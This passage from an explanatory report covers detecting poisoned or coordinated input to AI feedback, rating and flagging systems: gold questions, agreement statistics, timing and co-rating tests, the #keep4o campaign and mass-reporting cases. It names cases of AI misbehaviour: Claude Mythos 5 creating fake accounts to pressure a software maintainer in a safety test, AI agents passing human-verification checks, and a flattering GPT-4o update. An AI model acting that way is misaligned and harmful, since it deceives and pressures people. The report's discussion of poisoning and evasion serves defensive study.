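In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) measured how much malicious raters can distort results when ratings are numbers instead of labels. In one dataset, 38 workers scored the emotion in 700 texts from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The researchers then added enough malicious workers to make up about 10% of the total, or roughly one malicious rating for every ten honest ones on a targeted text. The average squared error on the targeted texts rose to 93.69, or a typical shift of just under ten points.

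The malicious workers rated like everyone else on texts whose results they had little chance of changing, which gave them more weight on the texts they did try to change. When 20% of workers were malicious, they ended up with higher weights than the honest workers, so an operator who banned the lowest-weighted raters would mostly have banned honest people. This attacker knew the weighting method and every honest rating. The attack was weaker when the attacker could see fewer ratings, which is a good reason not to show raters one another's answers.

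Fang and colleagues tried two defences. The first sorts the ratings for an item into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. On a dataset of temperature forecasts with 30% malicious workers, its average squared error was still 14.57, or a typical error of nearly four degrees. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. It worked better, but it requires knowing that an attack is under way and how many workers are malicious. In a real flood, the operator would have to guess.

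### Gold questions

Gold questions test raters against known answers instead of each other. Whitehill and colleagues also use them in the model itself, holding their labels fixed during the calculation to anchor every rater's estimated ability. In the example with seven raters, the colluders would get none of ten gold questions right, and the honest raters would get about eight. A model that starts from those scores reaches the correct answers.

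Scores on short tests are noisy. A rater with a true accuracy of 80% who answers 20 gold questions will usually score between 60% and 95%. Twenty questions are enough to catch random clicking, but separating good raters from average ones takes a hundred or more.

A rater who lies only occasionally will pass a general test of this kind. If 5% of the questions concern medicines, a random set of 20 gold questions will contain about one on that topic, and a single wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. The operator therefore needs gold questions on each topic where reversed answers would do harm. With ten questions on medicines, a rater who is 80% accurate will get four or fewer right about 0.6% of the time, so a score that low justifies a closer look. Testing 1,000 raters this way on five topics takes 50,000 answers, which at a minute each is more than 800 hours of work that produces no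 new labels.

Gold questions also have to stay secret. Someone with 40 accounts can compare the questions each account receives, and those that keep coming back are probably gold. The operator therefore has to retire gold questions regularly and make them look like the rest. Many preference pairs also have no correct answer. An operator can use pairs in which one answer is plainly broken or dangerous, but these mainly test whether a rater is paying attention.

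### A small trusted sample

The operator can instead wait for the ratings and then personally judge a few of the same items. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that this can work even when most raters are colluding. In their setting, raters score items from 0 to 1, and the operator wants to find the best fraction β of the items. An unknown fraction α of the raters is reliable, and the others may collude and know exactly how the reliable raters behave.

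The reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form one large group with similar rankings. If a fraction α of the raters are reliable, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, so no more than three when α is 30%. The operator compares each group's ratings with their own and keeps the group that matches best. When fewer than half the raters are reliable, the operator has to supply some ratings, because attackers could copy the reliable group's behaviour with the items shuffled, and the raters' data alone would not show which group was real.

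To find a set whose average quality is within ε of the best possible, the method needs about

1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each rater

and

ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²) ratings from the operator,

up to constant factors. Neither number grows with the size of the crowd, but both can be large. If half the raters are reliable and the operator wants the top 20% of items to within 0.1, the formulas give 400,000 ratings per rater and about 2,300 from the operator. Halving the share of reliable raters multiplies the work per rater by eight. Steinhardt and colleagues think that the requirement for raters could probably come down, while the operator's share is already close to the minimum.

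The guarantee also doesn't rule out a targeted attack. If the operator selects 2,000 items with ε at 0.1, the average can meet the target even if 200 of them are worthless, and those might be the ones the attacker cared about. The proof assumes that the operator assigns items at random, which is possible with a paid workforce but not on an open voting site.

The reasoning is still useful without the guarantee. An operator can group raters who tend to agree and compare each large group with a few hundred trusted ratings, drawn mostly from sensitive topics. Developers already use trusted human judgements in a similar way to improve ordinary data quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, used gold preference labels from people to guide a much larger volume of AI labelling.

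### Allowing for raters who err together

Another fix is to stop assuming that raters are independent and look at how often each pair agrees. Two honest raters who are each 80% accurate agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. The four colluders agree with each other every time and with an honest rater 20% of the time.

Traganitis and Giannakis turned this into a detection method. Agreement rates among honest raters follow a regular pattern, since each rate depends only on the two raters' confusion matrices and on how common each label is. The method treats raters who don't fit the pattern as suspected colluders and combines their votes on each item into one. With this method, the three honest raters would win outright against the four colluders on 51% of items and tie on another 38%, whereas before they lost every time.

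For a question with K possible labels, the method requires more than K² honest raters, so at least five for a yes-or-no question. It also assumes that colluders do not adjust their answers in response to honest raters' answers. Even then, it can only separate raters into two groups, and the operator needs either one trusted rater or an honest majority to tell which group is honest. One trusted rater is far easier to provide than thousands of gold questions, but if an attacker takes over that rater's account, the method will treat the colluders as honest.

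Some raters make similar errors without colluding. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) introduced FactorBT, which treats each choice as a mixture of real judgement and reactions to irrelevant features, such as which answer appeared on the left. It can correct only for features the operator has recorded, and operators don't record whether raters received the same instructions in a group chat. Evidence of such coordination has to come from the timing of votes and the links between accounts.

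### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction tries to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. A common version pays a rater when their answer matches another rater's on the same item, and deducts money when it matches that person's answer on an unrelated item. Marking everything as safe earns nothing, because it produces as many matches on unrelated items as on shared ones. If both labels are equally common, two honest raters with 80% accuracy match on 68% of shared items and 50% of unrelated ones, so each earns 18% of the full payment on average.

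Two colluders can do better by agreeing to mark every odd-numbered item as harmful and every even-numbered one as safe. They then match on all shared items and about half of unrelated ones, and earn 50%. Random pairing reduces this gain because a colluder will often meet an honest rater, but it helps less as the colluding group grows. *AVeCQ* (2023) describes related problems with paying workers by how close they come to the final answer. Workers may try to guess the result instead of reporting what they think, and a client who conspires with just two workers can skew it. The usual remedies are to pay everyone the same or to use only tasks with a known answer.

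Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification*, propose payments that keep workers from profiting by misreporting quality or colluding, but they tested them only in simulations. All such schemes assume that raters want the money. A company trying to move its own model up a ranking will accept losing a few cents per vote, and most public channels don't pay at all. Peer prediction is therefore useful for getting more effort from a paid workforce, but it is only a weak defence against a campaign.

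### Honest minorities

All these models assume that each item has a correct answer. That assumption is reasonable when raters judge whether a bug report is genuine, but much less so when they judge which of two answers is kinder, funnier or more respectful. Where people really differ, a reliability model can misclassify raters with a minority view as unreliable.

Suppose 70 raters prefer short answers and 30 prefer long ones, and everyone follows their own preference 90% of the time. Short answers win 66% of the votes, so a plain Bradley–Terry model puts them 0.66 points ahead. Crowd-BT fits the same votes better by giving the first 70 raters an η of 1 and the other 30 an η of 0, which counts the 30 raters' sincere preference for long answers as support for short ones. The gap then grows to 2.20, as though 90% of all votes had favoured short answers.

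Operators can prevent the worst of this by setting negative weights to zero. The minority's votes then have no influence on the result, but they no longer count for the other side.

Whether even that is acceptable depends on why the developer is asking. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three purposes. Raters may be extending the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers could handle. They may be supplying evidence about a question that has an answer. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave, for instance as representatives of the public. In the first case, the designers can fairly score raters by how well they match the designers' own labels. In the second, a reliability model is appropriate. In the third, reducing a rater's weight for disagreeing with the majority takes away part of their vote. The operator should then check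 only that each rater is a real, separate person who read the answers.

Developers have differed in how strictly they filter raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* contrasts two projects from 2022. One selected workers partly by agreement, while the other, at Anthropic, did not filter by agreement and banned only a small number of workers who were doing very poor work. Anthropic's researchers hoped that a larger, more varied dataset would be as valuable as a smaller, more thoroughly checked one. Light filtering protects raters in the minority but leaves more room for a careful attacker.

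A better answer is a mixture model, which assumes several groups of raters, each with its own set of scores, instead of forcing everyone into one ranking. It is fitted with the same two alternating steps, one estimating how likely each rater is to belong to each group and the other refitting each group's scores. In the example, it would find a group of 70 raters who put short answers 2.20 points ahead and a group of 30 who put long answers 2.20 points ahead. The developer can then decide openly how to handle the disagreement, perhaps by letting users choose a style or by favouring answers that both groups accept. A hierarchical model, like the one used for the clinicians, lets each rater differ from the average but keeps the estimates for raters with few ratings close to it, which suits small datasets.

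Group models are vulnerable to floods because 30 Sybil accounts with one consistent opinion look the same as 30 people who hold it sincerely. An attacker can gain influence by adding accounts if groups are weighted by their number of accounts, and needs only enough accounts to form a group if all groups are weighted equally. The operator should estimate each group's size from a random sample of verified users. If a group supplies 30% of the open votes but makes up only 2% of the sample, its opinion should count for about 2%, and the operator should investigate the source of the excess votes.

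## Detecting coordinated submissions

When one group supplies far more votes than it would in a random sample of users, the operator has to find out whether the extra votes come from a coordinated campaign. Coordination can leave traces in account details, timing, wording, choice of items and patterns of agreement. Most of these traces are easy to hide individually, but hiding all of them makes an attack slower and more expensive. Even together, they are usually a stronger reason to reduce an account's weight than to ban it.

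### Account and network traits

An operator can compare accounts before they have rated anything, by looking for a shared internet address, device, payment card or registration date. The rarer the shared trait, the stronger the evidence. Suppose two accounts run by one person share a certain trait 80% of the time, while a fraction f of unrelated accounts would match by chance. A match then multiplies the odds that one person runs both accounts by

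0.8/f

A match on an e-mail provider that 30% of users share multiplies the odds of coordination by only 2.7, while a match on a device configuration found in one account in 10,000 multiplies them by 8,000. The operator can multiply the factors for several traits only if the traits are independent. An internet address largely determines the city, so counting both exaggerates the evidence.

Registration dates are more useful for checking groups of accounts than pairs. If 2% of a site's accounts were registered in a particular week, about 12 of the 600 accounts behind a suspicious block of votes should date from that week. Finding 90 would be almost impossible by chance, but a news story could also have brought in many honest newcomers at once.

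Attackers can make their accounts look unrelated by routing traffic through ordinary home connections, giving each account its own browser profile, and opening accounts months ahead or buying old ones. Honest people who share a connection will also look linked. Shared traits are therefore useful for choosing which accounts to examine, but they are a poor reason to punish anyone.

### Timing

If a topic receives an average of λ ratings an hour and people act independently, the chance of exactly k ratings in an hour is

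λᵏe^(−λ)/k!

If submissions on a topic arrive independently at an average of two an hour, twelve or more should arrive in about 1.4 of every million hours. An operator who watches 10,000 such topics checks 240,000 topic-hours a day, so a threshold of twelve will give a false alarm about every three days. Real traffic also comes in bursts, so the operator should estimate the average rate from the same hour in earlier weeks and check the news before suspecting an attack.

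Timing can also link particular accounts. If two accounts often vote within a minute of each other, the operator can repeatedly shuffle each account's votes across days, keeping the time of day, and count how often the shuffled records contain as many close pairs as the real ones. This distinguishes accounts that follow the same script from people who both vote in the evening.

Attackers can avoid these tests by submitting votes slowly. Reversing the medicine topic takes 41 votes, which over four weeks would add fewer than two a day to the usual 48.

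### Near-duplicate text

A common measure for comparing written reports is Jaccard similarity, the number of short word sequences two texts share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. For example, "the model told my son to stop taking his tablets" and "the model told my mother to stop taking her tablets" each contain eight three-word sequences. They share three of the 13 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 3/13, or 23%. Two people writing independently would usually share fewer sequences.

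Comparing every pair among 100,000 reports would take about five billion comparisons. MinHash avoids most of them. It assigns a random-looking number to every word sequence and records the smallest number in each report. The chance that two reports have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, the fraction of all distinct word sequences in the two reports that appear in both. Repeating this with 100 different numberings gives each report a short signature, and only reports with partly matching signatures need a full comparison.

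An attacker can defeat checks for duplicate text by using a language model to rewrite one complaint a thousand ways. The operator can instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. But honest reports of the same fault also have similar meanings, so a match may show only that the reports are about the same subject.

Different people can send identical texts, so a match does not prove that the senders are fake. #keep4o's *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026), from a campaign to keep OpenAI's GPT‑4o model, gives subscribers a ready-made e-mail in English, German and French, with blanks for their name and country. Copies in the same language would have a similarity score close to 1, but an English copy and a German copy would score close to 0, so the score would miss that they were coordinated.

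### Shared choice of items

Suppose two accounts each rate 50 of 10,000 items at random. On average they should share

50 × 50/10,000 = 0.25 items

The chance of sharing exactly k is

C(50, k) × C(9,950, 50 − k)/C(10,000, 50)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Sharing ten or more has a probability of about one in 30 trillion. A site with 100,000 accounts has about five billion pairs, so even after checking all of them, an operator who finds such a match has strong evidence of a link. Three shared items mean far less, since about 0.2% of unrelated pairs share at least three, which comes to roughly ten million pairs.

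People favor popular items rather than choosing at random, though. If everyone gives half their ratings to the same 100 popular items, two strangers will share about six, and about one pair in twenty will share ten or more. The operator therefore has to calculate the expected overlap from each item's popularity, or give more weight to rarely rated items. Two accounts that both rated an obscure question about one supplement are more suspicious than two that both rated the site's front-page example.

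An attacker can hide by rating many unrelated items or by using each account on only one target. Assigning items at random makes overlap in the items that accounts rate less useful for detection, because accounts no longer choose what they rate. But it also stops attackers from choosing their targets, which usually matters more than detecting them.

### Agreement beyond chance

Once two accounts have rated the same items, the operator can compare their answers. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

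κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Two independent raters who are each 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions agree 68% of the time, which gives a κ of 0.36 when chance agreement is 50%. Two accounts that agree on 39 of 40 items have a κ of 0.95. Independent raters with 80% accuracy would agree on at least 39 of 40 only about four times in a million.

Accounts can agree often without colluding when items are easy, so repeated agreement with each other against the majority is stronger evidence of coordination. Reliability models may treat this agreement as a sign of skill, whereas a coordination test flags it for further investigation. An attacker can easily lower the accounts' chance-corrected agreement (κ) by making them answer at random on everything except the target.

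### Clusters on a co-rating graph

Some campaigns are obvious across a group of accounts but hard to see in any single pair. In a co-rating graph, each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts that rated more of the same items than chance would explain. To build the graph, the operator lists who rated each item, adjusts for popular items, calculates the overlap for each pair, and draws a line wherever the overlap passes a threshold.

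On the same site of 100,000 accounts with 50 ratings each, a threshold of five shared items would link about one unrelated pair in 200,000. That produces roughly 23,000 links by chance, so a single link is weak evidence of coordination. But if 41 accounts all rate the same five obscure items, each links to the other 40, making 820 links in total, while an honest account averages about half a link. If honest accounts chose items at random, the operator should not expect to find even three that all link to one another.

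A simple way to find such a group is to delete every account with fewer than ten links and repeat until no more accounts drop out. This leaves what graph theorists call the 10-core. Here it would contain the campaign and probably nothing else. Community-detection methods are more flexible. A popular one searches for the division into groups that maximises

Σ(A_ij − d_i d_j/2L)

over all pairs within the same group, where A_ij is 1 if accounts i and j have a link and 0 otherwise, d_i is the number of links that account i has, and L is the total number of links. The subtracted term is the number of links expected by chance, so very active accounts do not form a group merely because they are active. On a large graph this method can merge a small campaign with its neighbours, so it is worth running the simpler test too.

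Legitimate groups such as pharmacists, Hungarian speakers and fans of one game will also form dense clusters, so the operator should check whether a cluster's accounts also share unusual registration dates or vote at unusual times. An attacker can break up the cluster by using a separate set of 41 accounts for each of the five targets. Even when the clustering test catches nobody, it therefore raises the number of accounts the attacker needs from 41 to 205.

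### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Suppose 1,000 of the site's 100,000 accounts belong to a coordinated campaign, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of honest accounts. It would flag 950 campaign accounts and 1,980 honest ones, so only 32% of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign. If the campaign had only 100 accounts, that share would be below 5%.

Requiring a second, independent signal before flagging an account greatly reduces false positives. If the second signal picks up 60% of campaign accounts and 1% of honest ones, then 570 campaign accounts and about 20 honest ones will trip both signals, so 97% of the flagged accounts will belong to the campaign. However, the operator will then miss 430 of the campaign's 1,000 accounts. The benefit also shrinks if both signals flag the same honest accounts, such as those of a class of students who share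 an internet connection and submit ratings during one lesson.

The share of guilty accounts also varies by topic. Suppose the campaign casts 41 votes, each from a separate account, on the medicine topic, which has 200 honest votes. The detector flags about 39 of the campaign's votes and four honest ones, so 91% of the flagged votes on that topic are guilty. An operator who does not know this in advance can estimate the campaign's share of the topic as

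(share flagged − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here 43 of 241 votes, or about 18%, are flagged, and the formula gives (0.178 − 0.02)/(0.95 − 0.02), or 17%. The operator can therefore see that a topic is under attack without knowing which individuals are responsible.

The operator needs to know the detector's error rates. They can measure the false alarm rate on users whose identities they have already checked, and the detection rate by paying testers to run a small fake campaign. A detection rate calculated from past campaigns would be too high, because the record includes only the campaigns that somebody caught.

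### Down-weight, hold or ban

The right response depends on the probability p that the flag is correct and on what each mistake would cost. If wrongly banning an honest person costs H and leaving a coordinated account active costs C, a ban is worthwhile only when

p > H/(H + C)

If wrongly banning an account does 20 times as much harm as leaving a coordinated account active, a ban makes sense only when the probability that the account is coordinated exceeds 95%. At a probability of 32%, a ban makes sense only if leaving a coordinated account active would do more than twice as much harm as a wrongful ban.

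For votes, reducing weight is usually better because the operator can reverse it. Suppose p is the probability that one party controls a whole group of m accounts. The group then contributes an expected

(1 − p)m + p

independent opinions. With 41 accounts and a p of 90%, that is five, so each account should count for about an eighth of a vote. In the medicine example, the permissive answer would have 85 votes against 120 for the cautious one. The operator would recover the original result without having to ban anyone.

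An entry is worth holding for review when the outcome matters and a person can resolve the doubt. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 2,930 flagged accounts would take almost 490 hours, while reviewing only those that failed both tests would take about 100. The operator can save more time by reviewing only flags that could change a result.

Reports need different treatment from feedback because a coordinated report can still be true. If fifty linked accounts report the same dangerous answer, the operator should group the reports and test the claim once rather than delete them. It is best to ban accounts only when there is strong evidence that one party controls them, such as a shared payment card combined with matching behaviour, and people need a way to appeal.

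### How far AI has weakened these checks

Survey researchers have long used attention checks to remove bots and careless respondents. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers surveys as if it were a person. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard checks, including logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", which are questions meant to expose software by the way it answers them.

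If a synthetic respondent fails each check only 0.2% of the time, ten checks will catch about 2% of such respondents. Pooling the results across a suspected group is more effective. Suppose honest people fail 5% of checks. If 100 honest accounts each take ten checks, they should have about 50 failures in total, while 100 synthetic accounts would have about two, which is suspiciously few. But an attacker who expects this test can instruct the agents to make occasional mistakes.

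Detectors of AI-written text are a poor way to identify coordinated submissions. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy. In the company's tests, it had recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 reports, such a detector would flag 260 of them along with 810 written by people. Detectors can also make more mistakes with some groups of writers than others. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. Those detectors are now old, but even a perfect one would show only that AI wrote the text. Many honest people use AI to translate or tidy their reports, and a report written by AI may still be true.

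One operator can now also run many personas at once. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a 2026 article by Schroeder and colleagues, warns of swarms whose members keep separate identities and memories, vary their wording and adapt to people's replies, but it does not measure how often such swarms evade detection. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

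AI has weakened checks on wording and competence the most. It has had less effect on signals that depend on scarce resources, such as aged accounts and payment cards, or on the campaign's purpose. A campaign still has to put enough votes on its target to change the result, even if its accounts appear human.

### Spam on paid platforms

These checks are also needed when raters are paid. Scale AI, a company that supplies human-made training data, ran a programme called Bulba Experts to help train Google's AI systems. Futurism reports that internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. describe eleven months of heavy spam between March 2023 and April 2024. Contributors who were supposed to be experts submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT models, and often still got paid.

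Scale disputed the story. Its spokesman told Inc. that the company had safeguards that found and removed spam before anything reached customers, according to *AI Management* (2025), a blog post about the investigation. The post also quotes a former contributor who said the programme had no authentication at first. It is unclear from the reports how much spam, if any, reached Google's models. The people they describe were trying to earn money with little effort, not to teach a model anything in particular.

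A check at sign-up is not enough, because someone who passes an expert test can sell or lend the account. A sudden change in an account's device, working hours, speed or accuracy is a useful warning sign, especially if several accounts change at once. A legitimate worker may have bought a new laptop, so the sensible response is to repeat the identity check and the expert test before accepting more work.

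### The campaign to keep GPT‑4o

These methods help least when real people coordinate openly. The best-documented example in AI began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT‑5 and removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT. The next day, company staff answered questions on Reddit, where pleas for GPT‑4o's return were the biggest recurring theme, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*).

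The campaign continued under the hashtag #keep4o. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts on X from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, in 38 languages. Posting peaked around the model's first removal and its final retirement, so a timing test would have flagged the posts even though the cause was public. According to Sources' *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup*, supporters also overwhelmed a livestream question session in October and the chat of a podcast with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in February. One of the podcast's hosts mentioned thousands of messages about GPT‑4o. This is a mild form of exhaustion, because questions on other subjects would have been hard to notice.

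On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to switch and preferred its warmth. It said their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT‑4o each day.

In *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement demanded continued access to GPT-4o, a public apology and the release of the model's weights, which would let others run it. The movement also threatened to cancel subscriptions en masse. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on schedule. Supporters were still asking for the weights in October 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-4o is due to leave OpenAI's service for developers on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters'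 *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

The campaign therefore won a six-month reprieve and some influence over later models, but not its main demand. Nothing in these reports suggests that fake users drove it, but the two studies of its posts did not test whether each account belonged to a different person.

### Counting, sampling or discounting an open campaign

The case for counting feedback from organised customers is that they are real people and the decision affects them. Their opinions are no less sincere because someone asked them to speak up, and a company that discounts organised customers can dismiss almost any protest. Someone who would lose a tool they use every day has more at stake than someone who would never notice it was gone.

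A count of posts can badly misrepresent who is speaking. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the campaign's first nine days. Ten of the 381 accounts wrote 28% of them, while more than half the accounts posted only once. Counting each account once would reduce the ten most active accounts' share to 2.6%, but it still would not show how many silent users agreed.

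A count can also misrepresent what people want. Among the posts in Wu's study that made an explicit demand, 42% asked OpenAI to restore or keep access to GPT‑4o, but 46% asked it to explain itself or take responsibility for its decisions. Software coded these posts, and Wu's checks on the coding are unfinished, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, an operator who recorded every post as a vote for GPT‑4o would have missed the demands for explanation and responsibility.

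Sampling accounts better for silent users, provided the operator samples the right people. OpenAI's 0.1% figure for GPT-4o use shows why choosing them is hard. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, applied the figure to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. Other sources applied it to 800 million weekly users and got 800,000. The campaign objected that a low share of all users was a poor measure of demand among subscribers, because most users had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o.

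A random sample of 2,000 ChatGPT users would probably include only two people who used GPT‑4o that day. The company should therefore take one sample from all users, to learn how common the preference is, and another from recent users of the model, to learn how much its loss would affect them. These samples would give the company better numbers for its decision, but it would still have to judge how to weigh a large loss for a few people against a small benefit for many.

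Discounting is most justified when the input would train a model that everyone uses. A campaign of people who value warmth could make the model more flattering for users who never asked for it, and OpenAI had already reversed a GPT‑4o update for excessive flattery. *Sources* also mentions 13 consolidated lawsuits, including allegations that GPT‑4o isolated users and reinforced delusions. These are reasons to limit how far any preference can change the model, but not to treat the campaigners as fake. Repeated entries from the same person should be discounted, but that person's opinion should still count once.

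Some of the campaign's claims can be checked directly, however many people submit them. Its complaint guide cites a test in which refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.0% with GPT‑4o to 17.7% with GPT‑5.2, and OpenAI could rerun that test. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested another common complaint, that the newer models had lost their empathy, and concluded that empathy was not what had changed.

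A fair policy would give each person one vote, use samples to estimate how widely others share the view, and investigate factual claims on their merits. Wu found posts objecting that critics had called supporters fake accounts or spam. Operators should publish their policy before a campaign begins, because a company that chooses its counting rule during a protest will struggle to show that it didn't pick the rule to get the result it wanted.

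## Community flagging and mass reporting

In a mass-reporting campaign, people work together to flag an account or a piece of content on false grounds to get it taken down. Unlike the #keep4o campaigners, who were trying to persuade a company, they can succeed without persuading anyone if software acts on the number of flags.

### What a flag sets off

The simplest systems hide an item once k accounts have flagged it, so anyone with k accounts can hide any item. If the threshold is ten and accounts cost $0.50 each, hiding the first item costs $5. Hiding more costs almost nothing if the attacker reuses the accounts.

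Raising the threshold means attackers need more accounts to remove an item, but it also leaves harmful content visible for longer. If one viewer in 1,000 flags a harmful image, a threshold of ten flags hides it after about 10,000 views, while a threshold of 100 hides it after about 100,000. A fixed threshold can also hide popular harmless content. If one viewer in 10,000 flags a harmless image out of dislike or by mistake, it will reach ten flags after about 100,000 views without any campaign. Dividing flags by views avoids this but makes items with small audiences easier to hide. At a threshold of one flag per 1,000 views, two accounts can hide an item that 2,000 people have seen.

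Other operators use the flag count only to send an item to a human reviewer. False flags then waste reviewers' time instead of deciding the outcome. The operator can limit the waste by grouping flags on the same item, so that five thousand flags on one image need only one review. Once a reviewer has cleared the image, the operator can ignore further flags unless the image changes or someone makes a new allegation. An attacker who wants to fill the queue therefore has to flag many different items.

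Flags can also become training labels for a moderation classifier, a model that predicts whether content breaks the rules. Suppose a campaign falsely flags 150 of the 200 posts that contain a protest slogan. A classifier trained on those flags may learn that the slogan is a sign of rule-breaking and then block new posts that nobody has flagged. Training only on reviewers' decisions prevents this if the reviewers judge the content and not the number of complaints.

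### Weighting flags by the flagger's record

An operator can give more weight to people whose earlier flags proved correct. One simple weight is

(upheld flags + 1)/(reviewed flags + 10)

A new account has a weight of 0.1. An account with 45 of its 50 flags upheld has a weight of 0.77, and one with none of its 20 flags upheld has a weight of 0.03. If the system hides an item when the weights of the accounts flagging it total 3, it takes 30 new accounts to hide an item, but only four with 45 of 50 flags upheld.

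Building four such records takes 200 flags, or a little over three hours at a minute each. When a reviewer rejects the four flags behind a false removal, each account's weight falls only from 0.77 to 0.75, so the same four accounts can hide a second item before they need a fifth. If the operator counts a plainly dishonest flag as ten failures, their combined weight drops to 2.6 after the first attack, which is too low to hide a second item.

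A flag should count as upheld only if a person checked the item and agreed with the flag. If the system counts a flag as correct whenever the item disappears, a group that gets harmless posts hidden will have its flags given more weight after each success.

When there is no coordinated campaign, flags can be quite reliable. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) examined Yahoo Answers, where human inspectors checked abuse reports, mostly within a day. People who filed more reports had more of them upheld, and the study concluded that users were not generally exploiting the system. But that correlation does not show what share of reports was correct, and an attack on a few people may not be visible in a site-wide pattern.

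### Flags on chatbots and generated content

On an AI product, the effect of a flag depends on who can see the flagged item. Only one user sees a private chatbot answer, so hiding it achieves little. The flag matters only if the developer uses it to find faults or train a model, as OpenAI did with thumbs ratings for GPT‑4o. If a developer trained a safety filter on flags, a campaign that flagged every answer about one medicine could make the chatbot refuse to discuss that medicine with anyone.

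A published chatbot, a shared conversation or an image in a public gallery resembles a social media post in that a false flag can make it unavailable to its maker and its audience. Under Google Play's policy on AI-generated content, apps must let users report offensive output without leaving the app, and developers should use the reports to inform their filtering and moderation. Flagging is therefore a standard feature of these apps, but the developer still has to decide how much a flag should count.

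### Documented campaigns

The best-documented campaigns targeted people on social media, not AI products. Meta (2021) announced in December that it had removed a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. Its members sent hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against their targets. They relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so a search for fake identities alone would have missed many of the accounts involved.

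An extract from Meta's report, reproduced by Hack Liberty, describes a tactic that doesn't depend on a large number of reports. Many operators created fake accounts that posed as their targets, then reported the real accounts as impostors. A reviewer who compared only the two profiles could easily have removed the wrong one.

Meta had already acted against a separate Vietnamese group, E47, that July. E47 mobilised its members to report posts they disliked, according to VOI's *Facebook Removes Network Of Accounts Used To Report Posts From Anti-government Activists*. The Vietnamese government said the accounts in the later network belonged to "anti-state" elements, a claim that Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government* called false.

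A more recent case comes from Albania, where protests began in May 2026 against a €1.4 billion luxury development on a protected stretch of coast. *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania's Flamingo Revolution*, by the advocacy group Repro Uncensored, documents dozens of confirmed cases in which platforms removed posts or restricted or disabled accounts. Most appeared to involve coordinated copyright complaints, and some accounts received several notices within minutes. In at least one case, the person filing the complaints admitted receiving $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down multiple accounts.

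Instagram had closed 23 profiles by 3 September, including that of opposition party leader Agron Shehaj, according to the Albanian news report *Publikojnë aktivitetet e protestës, mbyllen profilet në "Instagram" të 23 personave* (2026). Shehaj said hundreds had been closed. In Skai.gr's *H Meta μπλοκάρει λογαριασμούς στο Instagram που αντιδρούν στο τουριστικό project* (2026), users said they had received copyright notices even for material they had made themselves.

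Meta said it was reviewing the cases and had restored some accounts it had removed by mistake, according to InternetUA's *Meta блокує акаунти албанців, які протестують проти курорту, пов'язаного з зятем Трампа* (2026), which cites a Politico article. Other users faced limits on livestreaming and joint posts with other accounts. In a statement published in Media and Information Agency's *Qeveria nuk ka asnjë rol dhe kapacitet teknik për çaktivizimin*, the government denied any role.

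Meta's admission confirms that some removals were wrong, but the evidence that the complaints were coordinated comes mainly from the advocacy group, and nobody has established who paid for them. The case also shows why an operator should look beyond flag thresholds. US copyright law protects a platform from liability if it acts quickly on a valid notice, so the platform has a reason to remove content after a single complaint. Anyone planning a false report will look for the category that leads to removal with the least checking. The operator should therefore assess how hard it is to get content removed under each category of complaint, and require stronger evidence to disable a whole account than to hide one post.

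### Community Notes

The main alternative to counting is to look for agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, where contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts and other contributors rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta, TikTok and Google have since adopted similar systems. Because a note leaves the post in place, a wrong decision usually does less damage than a wrongful removal.

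The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

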